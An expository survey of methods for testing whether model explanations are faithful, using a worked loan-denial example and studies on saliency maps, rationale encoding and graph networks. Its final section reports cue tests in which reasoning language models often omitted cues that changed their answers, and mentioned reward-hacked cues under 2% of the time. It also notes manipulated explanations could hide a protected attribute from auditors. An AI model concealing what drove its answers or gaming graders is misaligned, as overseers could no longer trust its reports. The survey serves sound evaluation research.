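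The lender first chooses an approved applicant as the reference input. It then uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the two applicants' log-odds of default, log(p/(1 − p)), among the features. It counts features that measure nearly the same thing as one. The largest contributions become the reasons.

Nair and colleagues show this with 50,000 simulated credit-card customers, each described by ten features. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 25%, and one refused applicant has a chance of 85.8%. When the ten features are treated separately, the largest contributions are the number of accounts 30 days late (31.3%), the amount past due (28.9%) and the age of the credit history (26.5%). A notice listing the top two reasons would therefore cite late payment twice. After related features are grouped, late payment contributes 75.7% and credit age 30.2%, while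 balances contribute a small negative share. The notice would then list two distinct problems.

The procedure looks like an explainer, but Shanklin and colleagues show that it has a fidelity test built in. Picking the k largest contributions gives the same notice as maximising

corr( s(x) − s(x with G replaced), |N ∩ G| / k )

where N is the set of k factors in the notice and G is a random set of factors that take the reference applicant's values. If there are m factors and G contains t of them, G has a weight proportional to 1 / [C(m, t) · t · (m − t)], where C(m, t) is the number of sets of that size. In the loan example this gives equal weight to all six ways of replacing one or two features. The correlation is 0.45 for a notice that names D and 0.15 for one that names L or H. So the bank's procedure agrees with sufficiency here and disagrees with comprehensiveness.

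Shanklin and colleagues examine whether this is the right test for a denial notice, focusing on the choice of reference applicant and the treatment of features that act together.

They find good reasons to use a reference applicant who only just qualified. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and it should show applicants where they fell short. The regulation's official commentary also lists comparison with people at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their demonstration uses the 75th percentile of every feature, which gives a 1.6% chance of default, far below the 25% limit.

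The choice of comparison changes the reasons listed in the notice. Suppose our lender compares the applicant with someone whose only risk factor is high debt, and whose score of 2 is just under the cut-off of 2.5. The gap to explain is then 3 points. L and H get 1.5 each and D gets none, so debt goes from being the leading reason to not being a reason. That seems right, since the lender approves people with the same debt. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) finds the same effect in real credit records. Heavy use of revolving credit, such as credit cards, became the largest contribution once the comparison group consisted of approved applicants with more similar histories of late payment.

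A reference close to the cut-off has drawbacks too. Our applicant has two equally close approved neighbours. Comparing the applicant with the one who has no late payment attributes all 3 points to L, while comparing them with the one who has a long history attributes all 3 to H. Nair and colleagues add that the lender only estimates the boundary from data, and that using a different reference for every applicant is hard to explain to customers.

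It is still unsettled how explanations should treat features that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to the log-odds, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley rule splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice that gives two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting the card-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

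Ranking factors by the effect of removing each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If the loan model becomes s = 2D + 3(L or H), either L or H is enough to trigger the penalty. Our applicant still scores 5, with the same Shapley values of 2, 1.5 and 1.5. Clearing either L or H brings approval under the original model, but under the new one it leaves the score at 5. A ranking by single removals would therefore give no weight to L or H, even though the applicant must clear both. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that handles both cases. They also leave the other parts of the procedure's test, its scoring and its use of a correlation, to future work.

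### When the test is at fault

In the loan example, every altered applicant could exist, but altering real data can produce impossible applicants. If a tester sets the number of overdue accounts to zero and leaves the amount overdue unchanged, the altered applicant has an overdue balance but no overdue accounts. The training data contain few such applicants, if any, so the model's score for them may reflect how it extrapolates rather than what it relies on. Nair and colleagues grouped related features partly to avoid this problem.

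In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour. The accuracy of a network trained to classify the original photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the altered images looking unfamiliar to it.

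An experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows why ROAR retrains the model after removing the top-ranked features. They used artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried information, and a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked like a good one. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until the 12 useless features had been removed. They then used ROAR on three large image datasets, where three popular gradient-based explainers that had seemed to work without retraining did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine 15 noisy estimates, did far better.

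But ROAR tests a different model from the one that made the decisions, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the lender's data record late payments twice, once as a yes/no flag and once as an amount, and the model uses only the flag. After the tester removes the flag, a retrained model can learn the same thing from the amount. Accuracy hardly changes, and the flag looks unimportant, although the original model refused people because of it. Hooker and colleagues test at several levels of removal so that the drop in accuracy appears once they have removed every copy of the information. ROAR still gives no score for an individual explanation. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry attributions.

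Incidental details can also decide the result of a test without retraining. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) compared four explainers on 10,000 small photographs, using as a control an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the model. Gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel by the model's sensitivity to it, did best on AOPC when removed pixels were replaced with the average colour. A version of SHAP did best when they were replaced with random colours. Removing the least important pixels first reversed the ranking and put the edge detector in the top two, although in this test a faithful explanation should keep the model's score steady. This happened partly because painting an edge in the average colour changes its contrast but doesn't erase it.

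Tomsett and colleagues also measured whether each test ranked the explainers in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. A low value doesn't prove that a test is flawed, because even a perfect test would score low if different explainers were best for different images. But that wouldn't explain the effect of the fill colour. Tomsett and colleagues studied one network and one dataset, and they present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general verdict on the tests.

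Testing explanations on models with known reasons can resolve only some of the disagreements between fidelity tests. *XAI-Units* (2025) tests attribution methods this way, using small checks with known right answers, like unit tests in software engineering. Tomsett and colleagues had earlier tried something similar with images generated by rules, but they could do it only with very simple models, and the results did not match what they saw with more complex ones. Even when we know everything about a model, as with the loan model, we may not be able to say whether D or L is "the" reason. A known model settles only the questions that have one answer on any reading, such as whether a feature the model ignores should get an attribution of zero.

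The two diagnoses apply to different disagreements. When a ranking changes with the colour used to replace removed pixels, the test is at fault, because no user of the explanation cares about that colour. When sufficiency favours D and comprehensiveness favours L, more precise tests would still disagree, because they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several diverse tests and reporting where they disagree. That is sensible as long as nobody averages the results, since an average of sufficiency and comprehensiveness doesn't answer any question a loan officer or an applicant would ask.

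### When the explainers disagree

People are more likely to notice two explainers giving different reasons for one prediction than two tests giving different scores. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at work. Almost always, 22 of them ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the explainers disagreed. The data scientists counted it as disagreement when explainers gave different top features, a different order or opposite signs. Almost none compared the numbers, because LIME's weights and Shapley values are on different scales.

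Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

In the loan example, the Shapley values are 2, 1.5 and 1.5, and the weights fitted to the three nearest neighbours are 2, 3 and 3. For k = 1, feature agreement is 0, since the top feature is D in one list and L or H in the other. Neither explanation is wrong, because the Shapley values divide the whole gap among the features, while the weights describe changes to one feature at a time. A correspondence test that changes single features will favour the weights, so the choice of test largely determines the choice of explainer.

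Krishna and colleagues compared six explainers across four datasets and found that disagreement was common and seemed to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. On news articles, two explainers usually placed fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels showed almost no agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.001. Sampling error is an unlikely cause of the disagreement, because the researchers used far more samples than usual or ran the methods until the results settled.

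They then showed pairs of explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP more often than not. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement. The sample is small and more than four years old, but the findings fit the later survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which many users had no way to check an explanation's quality.

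*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that its explainers agree. Reviewers would then not have to choose between explainers, but two explainers can agree and both be wrong. Developers can also build models whose explanations make improper decisions look acceptable.

### Choosing a test from the use

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) argues that passing a test does not show an explainer to be valid whatever the task. If so, the choice of test has to start from what someone will do with the explanation. The analysis by Shanklin and colleagues, together with the evidence on unreliable tests, suggests four steps:

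1. Write down what the reader will conclude from the explanation and what they will do next. This picks the family of tests.
2. Choose the comparison that matches this conclusion, and keep the altered inputs realistic.
3. Decide what counts as a pass and whether to judge each case or an average.
4. Repeat the test with another sensible replacement value and with a random explanation as a control. If the ranking changes with the replacement value, the test cannot decide between the explainers.

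The team should decide all of this before it sees any results, because with three families of tests to choose from, it can find a test that makes almost any explainer look good.

An applicant who reads a denial notice will conclude that the named factors prevented approval, and may try to correct them. This calls for a dependence test that replaces each factor with the value from a reference applicant who only just qualified. Our applicant scores 5 and the lender refuses above 2.5, so a factor passes if replacing it lowers the score by at least 2.5, which is enough to reverse the denial. L and H pass because replacing either one lowers the score by 3, and D fails.

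The lender has to test the factors one at a time as well as together. With the original reference applicant, who has none of the three features, a notice naming D and L has a comprehensiveness of 5, the highest possible, even though D fails on its own. If no single factor passes, as under the "L or H" model, the lender should try pairs and make clear in the notice that the applicant has to correct both. The lender should also count the notices that fail instead of averaging the drops, because a large drop for one applicant doesn't make up for a misleading reason given to another.

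An engineer using explanations as **a debugging tool** has a batch of wrong predictions and wants to know which feature misled the model, in order to change the data or the model. A dependence test fits again, but it no longer matters whether the model's output rises or falls, so PGI, which counts both alike, is better than comprehensiveness. An average over the batch is fine because the engineer is looking for a pattern. For the cheek detector, the test would change the mouth and leave the cheeks alone, preferably by substituting a mouth from another video frame, since a grey patch would be unfamiliar to the network.

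ROAR retrains the model after removing features, which makes it unsuitable for a denial notice but useful to an engineer who plans to delete a feature and retrain. The engineer needs to know whether the new model will get the same information from other features. If accuracy barely drops after the mouth is removed from the training images, the new network may be relying on the cheeks or on another sign of a smile. The engineer would have to run the explainer again to find out which.

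Shanklin and colleagues mention a clinician who uses an explanation to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the explainer highlights a shadow on a lung scan, the clinician will conclude that the shadow supports the diagnosis and that nothing irrelevant, such as a label in the corner of the image, produced it. This calls for a test of retained support and invariance. A plain sufficiency test would show the model the shadow on a blank background, which is unlike any scan it was trained on. It is better to keep the shadow, vary the rest using material from other patients' scans where possible, and check whether the score holds. Because the clinician is treating one patient, the largest change in score matters more than the average change.

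A dependence test could mislead the clinician. If the scan contains two shadows and either is enough for the diagnosis, removing the highlighted one leaves the score unchanged. The explanation would then fail the test, although the clinician would be right to accept it.

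## Degenerate explanations and the tests that expose them

A low-fidelity explanation makes false claims about the model. For example, if an explainer credits all 5 points of our applicant's score to debt (D), we can remove the debt and see the score fall by only 2. A degenerate explanation has the right form, such as a list of numbers or a sentence, but contains little or no information about why the model decided this case as it did, so a tester has much less to refute. Some contain no false statements, and many do well on ordinary fidelity tests.

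### An empty explanation that adds up

An equal split of the 5 points gives 5/3 each to debt, the late payment (L) and the short history (H), regardless of how the model uses them. It adds up to 5, so it passes the sum check. The table compares the drops this split implies with the real drops.

| Features removed | Actual drop | Drop implied by the equal split | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 5/3 | 1/9 |
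| L | 3 | 5/3 | 16/9 |
| H | 3 | 5/3 | 16/9 |
| D, L | 5 | 10/3 | 25/9 |
| D, H | 5 | 10/3 | 25/9 |
| L, H | 3 | 10/3 | 1/9 |
| D, L, H | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The errors add up to 84/9, and dividing by the seven subsets gives an infidelity of 4/3, compared with 9/7 for the Shapley values and 36/7 for crediting everything to debt. Infidelity therefore easily detects the wrong explanation but barely detects the empty one, because an equal split is never very far off. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a more extreme case from image research, a deliberately wrong attribution called Fake-CAM that can outscore leading methods on existing measures.

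A tester can expose the equal split by swapping explanations between cases. The tester measures the fidelity of each case's own explanation, then replaces it with another case's explanation and measures again. If fidelity does not fall, the explanations are not specific to their cases.

Our lender refuses one other kind of applicant, who has a late payment and a short history but no debt. That applicant scores 3, with Shapley values of 0, 1.5 and 1.5. Values that add up to 3 would fit our applicant's score of 5 badly whatever their proportions, so we first multiply them by 5/3, which gives 0, 2.5 and 2.5. These rescaled values have an infidelity of 3 for our applicant, more than twice that of our applicant's own Shapley values. The equal split for the other applicant is 1, 1 and 1, which rescales to 5/3 each. This is the same as our applicant's equal split, so its infidelity stays at 4/3.

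Swapping explanations between cases requires no new explanations, only a second round of fidelity measurements. The test works best on tables of customer data, where every case has the same features. On photographs it can miss a degenerate explainer. An edge detector, for example, never uses the model, but its outlines fit only the picture they came from, so swapping them can still lower fidelity. Swapping accurate explanations can also leave fidelity unchanged if the model refused two applicants for the same reasons, so the tester should draw many pairs and include cases with different inputs and decisions.

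### The same reasons for everyone

INVASE is an explainer that learns to select the important features of each input. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) ran it on images of handwritten digits and found that it selected nearly the same pixels whatever the digit was. A classifier trained together with INVASE reached 93.1% accuracy from those pixels, but an independently trained classifier reached only 50.3% from the same pixels. The researchers suspect that INVASE optimises poorly when the input has many features.

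An operator can look for this failure by counting how many refusals give the most common set of reasons, but for our lender that count would be high every day even with a good explainer. Debt adds 2 points and the cut-off is 2.5, so the lender refuses only people who have both a late payment and a short history. If notices list the reasons whose removal would bring approval, every refused applicant gets the same two.

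Swapping identical notices changes nothing, so the exchange test cannot distinguish this explainer from a broken one. A dependence test can distinguish them by changing the feature the notice cites. Replacing the late payment gets both kinds of refused applicant approved. If a broken explainer attributed every refusal to the length of the surname, replacing the surname would change no decision.

### Attributions spread almost evenly

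Normalised entropy measures how evenly an attribution spreads over n features. The tester first converts the attributions into shares and then computes

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ |φⱼ|

entropy = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln n

where a share of zero contributes nothing to the sum. The result is 0 when one feature gets everything and 1 when all features get the same. The equal split therefore scores 1.

Unfortunately, our applicant's correct Shapley values score 0.99, because their shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The other refused applicant's values score 0.63. With three features the measure is nearly useless as an alarm, but it improves with more features. If ten features out of a hundred share the attribution equally, the entropy is 0.5, so a value near 1 would mean almost every feature counted about the same.

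Some scoring models add up many small effects of similar size, so a faithful attribution for them has to be evenly spread. High entropy can also occur when an applicant scores almost the same as the reference input. If the true attributions are all close to zero, the numbers are mostly sampling noise, and converting them to shares makes the noise look like an even spread. Recording the total size of the attributions alongside the entropy helps identify this case.

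### Explanations that do not depend on the model

An explanation can differ from case to case and still have nothing to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the output of some image explainers looked much like an edge detector's. They devised two tests to find out which explainers had this problem.

The first test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. After each step, the tester generates new explanation maps for the same images and compares them with the originals. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that describes the trained network should change.

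Randomizing the network changed the maps from plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel, and from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. So did maps from guided backpropagation combined with Grad-CAM.

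Adebayo and colleagues got mixed results for integrated gradients and gradient × input. When they compared signed values, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. But in the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input's shape appears in the maps, and a person checking them by eye could have accepted them.

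The second test trains a new network on shuffled labels until its predictions match those labels for more than 95% of the training examples, which it can only do by memorising them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant, so its explanation looked plausible.

We can run a version of the first test on the loan example by changing the model to s = D + 4(L and H). Our applicant still scores 5, but the Shapley values change from 2, 1.5 and 1.5 to 1, 2 and 2, while the equal split stays at 5/3 each. A lender that buys its model from a supplier and cannot change the weights could run a similar test by running the explainer on a different model.

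Some explanations should stay the same when the model's weights change. If debt is an applicant's only risk factor, it gets the whole score under any version of the loan formula, so the ranking never changes. Similarly, the black background in pictures of digits gets no score under any weights.

Later work questions how much a failed test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that the outcome also depends on how the tester randomises the weights. It suggests that randomising may make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. This noise could then change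 the map.

A pass proves even less, because an explainer that output new random numbers each time would pass easily. The test can rule out an explainer that ignores the model, but a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore concludes more than the test supports when it takes low similarity between maps before and after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones its model uses.

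Some attribution methods still seem to reflect the contents of an image more than what the model does with it. *Feature salience* (2026) added watermarks to images and found that every attribution method it studied gave the watermarked area more importance, regardless of how the model had been trained. A simple edge filter did the same. When the researchers inverted the colour encoding, the models were about as accurate as before, but the methods no longer behaved alike, and two of them were highly sensitive to the raw pixel values.

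### Selections that encode the answer

In some systems, a selector picks a rationale from the input and a predictor makes the decision from that rationale alone. This design does not guarantee fidelity, because developers usually train the two parts together and reward them for accurate predictions. The selector can then learn to encode the answer in its choice of features.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes the simplest case. The selector picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then be right every time just by checking which position the word came from. The rationale is as short as possible, but it explains nothing about why the text is negative or positive.

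They tested for such codes by training an extra predictor on the words the selector left out. If the rationale contains the real evidence, this predictor should perform poorly. The texts were beer reviews labelled by what the reviewer thought of the beer's appearance, and the rationales were about eight words long.

| System | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the leftover words |
|---|---|---|
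| Whole text as the rationale | 87.1% | 51.3% |
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Selector that knows the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, trained against the leftover predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The selector in the third row allowed as accurate predictions as the full text, even though it left out nearly all the evidence. In one review that called the beer cloudy and "pretty gross", a selector of this kind picked out little more than a full stop, "looks" and two instances of "no". The fix in the last row trains the selector against the leftover predictor, which sees only the unselected text, and rewards the selector for leaving nothing useful there.

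Even then, the predictor got 73.6% from the leftover words, far above the 51.3% it gets with no words. Some of this is probably harmless repetition. If a reviewer complains about the colour three times and the rationale includes one complaint, the other two remain in the leftover words.

Jethani and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case of encoding. An explainer called L2X selected one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor then identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. The pixel's position can identify the digit if L2X reserves a different position for each digit, even though the pixel's brightness can't.

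Their test, EVAL-X, scores the selections with a separate model trained on random sets of pixels, so this model has had no chance to learn the code. Its accuracy on L2X's single pixels was 11.4%, about chance for ten digits. Their own explainer, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random sets, and accuracy on its selections fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% under EVAL-X.

Jethani and colleagues found the same pattern on chest X-rays when the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% when measured with EVAL-X, close to chance for two classes of about equal size. Two radiologists ranked the four explainers on 50 X-rays and nearly always put REAL-X first, but this is evidence only that its explanations are plausible. A low EVAL-X score might also reflect a badly trained evaluator, since a single pixel is very different from the random sets of features it was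 trained on. They checked this by training a separate model for each set of features, and the scores were similar.

A subtler code hides a feature that determines which other features matter. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding in a way that covers this case. An explanation encodes when

P(y | values of the selected features, and that the explainer selected them) ≠ P(y | values of the selected features)

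where y is the outcome. In other words, the choice of features carries information that their values do not.

Their example has three coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. When c is 1, the outcome equals a 90% of the time, and when c is 0, it equals b 90% of the time. The explainer shows only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0. Someone who sees that a is 1 but ignores why the explainer chose a should put the probability that the outcome is 1 at 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if c is 1) and 0.5 (if c is 0). Someone who knows how the explainer chooses can infer that c is 1 and put the probability at 0.9. The explanation never shows c, although c determines whether a or b matters.

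Both research groups give a medical example. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death, but if the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that shows only the scan or the X-ray omits the blood test that made it relevant.

The leftover test does not detect this encoding. When c equals 1 and a is removed, the remaining flips contain no information about the outcome, so the selection looks perfect. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR, which retrains a model on what is left, gives this explanation its best possible score. EVAL-X does better, because an explanation that gets EVAL-X's highest possible score cannot be encoding. But when explanations are limited to one feature, none can reach that score. EVAL-X then ranks the encoding explanation first, with an average log-likelihood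 (higher is better) of −0.44, compared with −0.61 for always showing a and −0.69 for always showing c.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that the weakness matters in practice. It describes ten-word explanations of movie reviews built using only the model's predicted labels and statistics about which words go with which label. These explanations scored 83.7% on EVAL-X's accuracy measure, above the threshold meant to separate genuine explanations from codes.

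Puli and colleagues propose STRIPE-X, which uses a direct measure of the extra information in the choice of features. This measure is zero only when there is no encoding, and it is about 0.15 bits in the coin example. They prove that STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one, and they use it to find encoding in a language model's explanations for movie reviews.

This guarantee means that STRIPE-X must rank an explainer that always shows the same feature above the coin-flip explainer, even if that feature is useless, because a constant choice carries no information and so encodes nothing. STRIPE-X therefore needs a companion test that detects when an explainer gives the same reason for every input. The coin-flip explainer still has some value, since a is the best single feature to show when c is 1. Letting it show c as well would remove the encoding, so in a case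 like this it may be better to relax the limit on explanation length.

The same problem occurs in newer systems. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies selector-predictor systems that classify graphs, which are networks of linked nodes such as molecules. In the paper's simplest dataset, the right answer depends on whether a graph has more red or more blue nodes. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, so those two nodes reveal nothing about the answer. A selector can count the red and blue nodes, then highlight the green node for one answer and the violet node for the other. The predictor can then classify every graph correctly, but the explanation leaves out the red and blue nodes that determined the answer. The paper proves that several such systems can reach the best possible accuracy with explanations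 like this.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) gives a formal reason to expect problems with the explanations that self-explainable GNNs extract: they only need to reproduce the prediction.

Azzolin and colleagues then deliberately trained three systems to give degenerate explanations, such as highlighting punctuation in sentences labelled by sentiment. The systems' accuracy was usually within about two percentage points of that of the normal systems. They used these systems to measure how often fidelity tests reject degenerate explanations. The table gives the range over the three systems.

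| Test | Coloured nodes | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything except the explanation | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Remove the explanation | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Replace the rest with another case's | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| EST, their own test | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

The third test, which is related to the exchange test, keeps the highlighted part of the input in place and takes the rest from another input. It caught nearly all the degenerate explanations on two datasets and almost none on the other two, so its success on one kind of data doesn't reliably predict its success on another. EST, which allows all kinds of changes to the rest of the input, is the most consistent test, but it still missed around half of the degenerate explanations on two of the datasets.

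Degenerate explanations also appeared without deliberate training. An attacker could plant them to hide a model's use of a protected attribute. Azzolin and colleagues showed that a manipulated system can give explanations close to the ones people expect. An auditor who checked only whether the explanations were plausible would approve such a system.

### Text that restates the decision

A written explanation can be true and stable but uninformative. If a lender refuses applicants only for low scores, "Denied because the score was low" is true of every refusal. It only restates the rule that turns a score into a decision, so no fidelity test can refute it.

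A blog post, *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL*, offers a way to express what is missing. By Bayes' rule, reading an explanation e multiplies the probability that y is the right answer for input x by

P(e | x, y) / P(e | x)

If the explainer would produce the same sentence whether the refusal was right or wrong, this ratio is 1. The loan officer who reads that sentence has no more reason to override the model than before.

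To detect empty explanations, the tester can try to predict each one from the decision alone. If a single template reproduces nearly all of them, they probably add nothing. This test would also flag explanations that cite a fixed eligibility rule, such as "refused because the applicant is under 18", because their wording is always the same. But the tester can check that explanation by changing the applicant's age and seeing whether the decision changes. "The score was low" can't be checked this way because it doesn't name an input that anyone could change.

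### Numerical failures

Some degenerate explanations come from a sound method set up badly. If a lender estimated Shapley values from a single random order to save computation, our applicant's attribution would be either 2, 3 and 0 or 2, 0 and 3, both of which add up to 5. One version assigns 3 to the late payment and 0 to the short history, and the other does the reverse.

Rerunning the explainer with different random numbers reveals the problem, as long as the tester compares values and not ranks. The late payment and the short history are exactly tied at 1.5, so about half of the runs will put the late payment ahead and half the short history. This happens even with 10,000 orders, when both estimates are normally within 0.03 of the truth. A tester who compared ranks would see a failure, although the explanation has converged.

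The wrong reference input can erase an explanation completely. Adebayo and colleagues give the formula for integrated gradients, which for feature i is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients averages the model's sensitivity to a feature along a straight line from the reference input x′ to the case x, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature's value. If the reference equals the case, no feature changes and every attribution is zero. Shapley values are also zero, because replacing a feature with its own value has no effect. The sum check still passes, because the attributions add up to the difference between the two scores, which is also zero.

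A software error could make the reference input x′ identical to the input x, for instance by filling x′ from the application that the model is scoring. Every attribution would then be zero. The operator can compare x with x′ before each explanation and count the explanations in which all attributions are zero. Such an explanation is correct when the reference is a typical applicant and the case is also typical, because there is no difference to explain.

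### Faithful explanations of bad models

An explanation that looks absurd may accurately describe a model that behaves absurdly. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, tested whether fidelity scores can reveal that a model has become worse. They damaged a photograph classifier by adding noise to 5%, 10% or 30% of its layers, and trained other classifiers on data with the same percentages of wrong labels. The faithfulness correlation of seven explainers, averaged over 10,000 test images, barely changed.

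A fidelity measure should behave this way, because a damaged model still has behaviour to describe. The weight test of Adebayo and colleagues instead checks whether the explanation changes when the model does. A good explainer gives a different explanation for the damaged model, and that explanation can be just as faithful as the old one.

Suppose a training error leaves the lender with a model that adds 5 points for a surname longer than eight letters and ignores everything else. The surname explainer, which was degenerate for the original model, is now exactly right for an applicant with a long surname, with an infidelity of 0. Replacing the explainer would remove the only sign that something is wrong with the model.

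Fel and colleagues propose two further measures, both of which did fall as the damage increased. They train five models, each on a different four-fifths of the data, and compare the models' explanations for the same image. One measure is higher when explanations stay similar across models that are right, and the other is higher when explanations differ between a model that is right and one that is wrong. However, methods that multiply by the input can get higher similarity scores simply from the shape of the input, a weakness that the weight test also exposed.

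These measures depend on both the model and the explainer, so a low value doesn't show which one to repair. Fidelity tests with a random control help identify it. If changing the surname affects the score more than the control does, the explainer is working, and the lender needs to stop using the model. If changing the surname has no effect on the score, the model may be fine, and the loan officer should stop relying on the explanations until someone fixes the explainer.

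## Explanations written by or about language models

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads the whole application and writes a paragraph for the loan officer, such as "I recommend refusal because the applicant's recent record shows signs of strain." The officer may prefer this to the numbers 2, 1.5 and 1.5, but removal tests don't suit it because they need something to remove, and the form has no field for "strain". Deleting the late payment might leave traces of it in the bank statements or the covering letter. The paragraph may also draw on general knowledge about borrowers that isn't in the application.

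When the model writes its reasons also matters. If they come after the answer, deleting them can't change it. In a chain of thought, the reasons come first and feed into the answer, so a tester can delete them and see whether the answer changes. But the application is still in the prompt, and the model may reach the same answer from that alone.

Removal tests also check only the reasons that an explanation names, whereas the main danger with fluent text is that it leaves out a reason. Researchers therefore supply a cause themselves and check whether the text mentions it.

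### Planting a cue

In a cue test, the tester asks the model a question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. For the lender, the cue might be a broker's note calling the applicant "a safe bet". If the note changes the model's decision from refusal to approval but the explanation cites only the applicant's income, the explanation is unfaithful.

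Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), their cues included a pattern in the position of the correct answers and an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers followed the cues, but their reasoning did not mention them.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to two models that write long chains of thought before answering. According to Young, the researchers added six kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions from the exam-question sets MMLU and GPQA. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When further training led a model to exploit cues for reward, it mentioned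 them less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where a cue changed the answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the cue. It found that 69.7% did, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended little on the model's size but a great deal on the kind of cue.

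| Cue | What the prompt adds | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A data tag gives this answer as the key | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

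Models mentioned social-pressure cues least often and cues that involved breaking a rule most often, possibly because training encourages models to flag ethical violations. Young had expected the subtler cues to be mentioned least. The unethical cue also included an instruction to use the information, which probably made a mention more likely. These results are a problem for a lender, because a broker's recommendation or an earlier decision on file resembles the social-pressure cues more than the rule-breaking ones.

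DeepSeek-R1's mention rate was 74.8% in this test, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young's cues were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the tests. A mention rate therefore depends on the cue and the judge as well as the model. A lender should test with cues that resemble the material in its own files.

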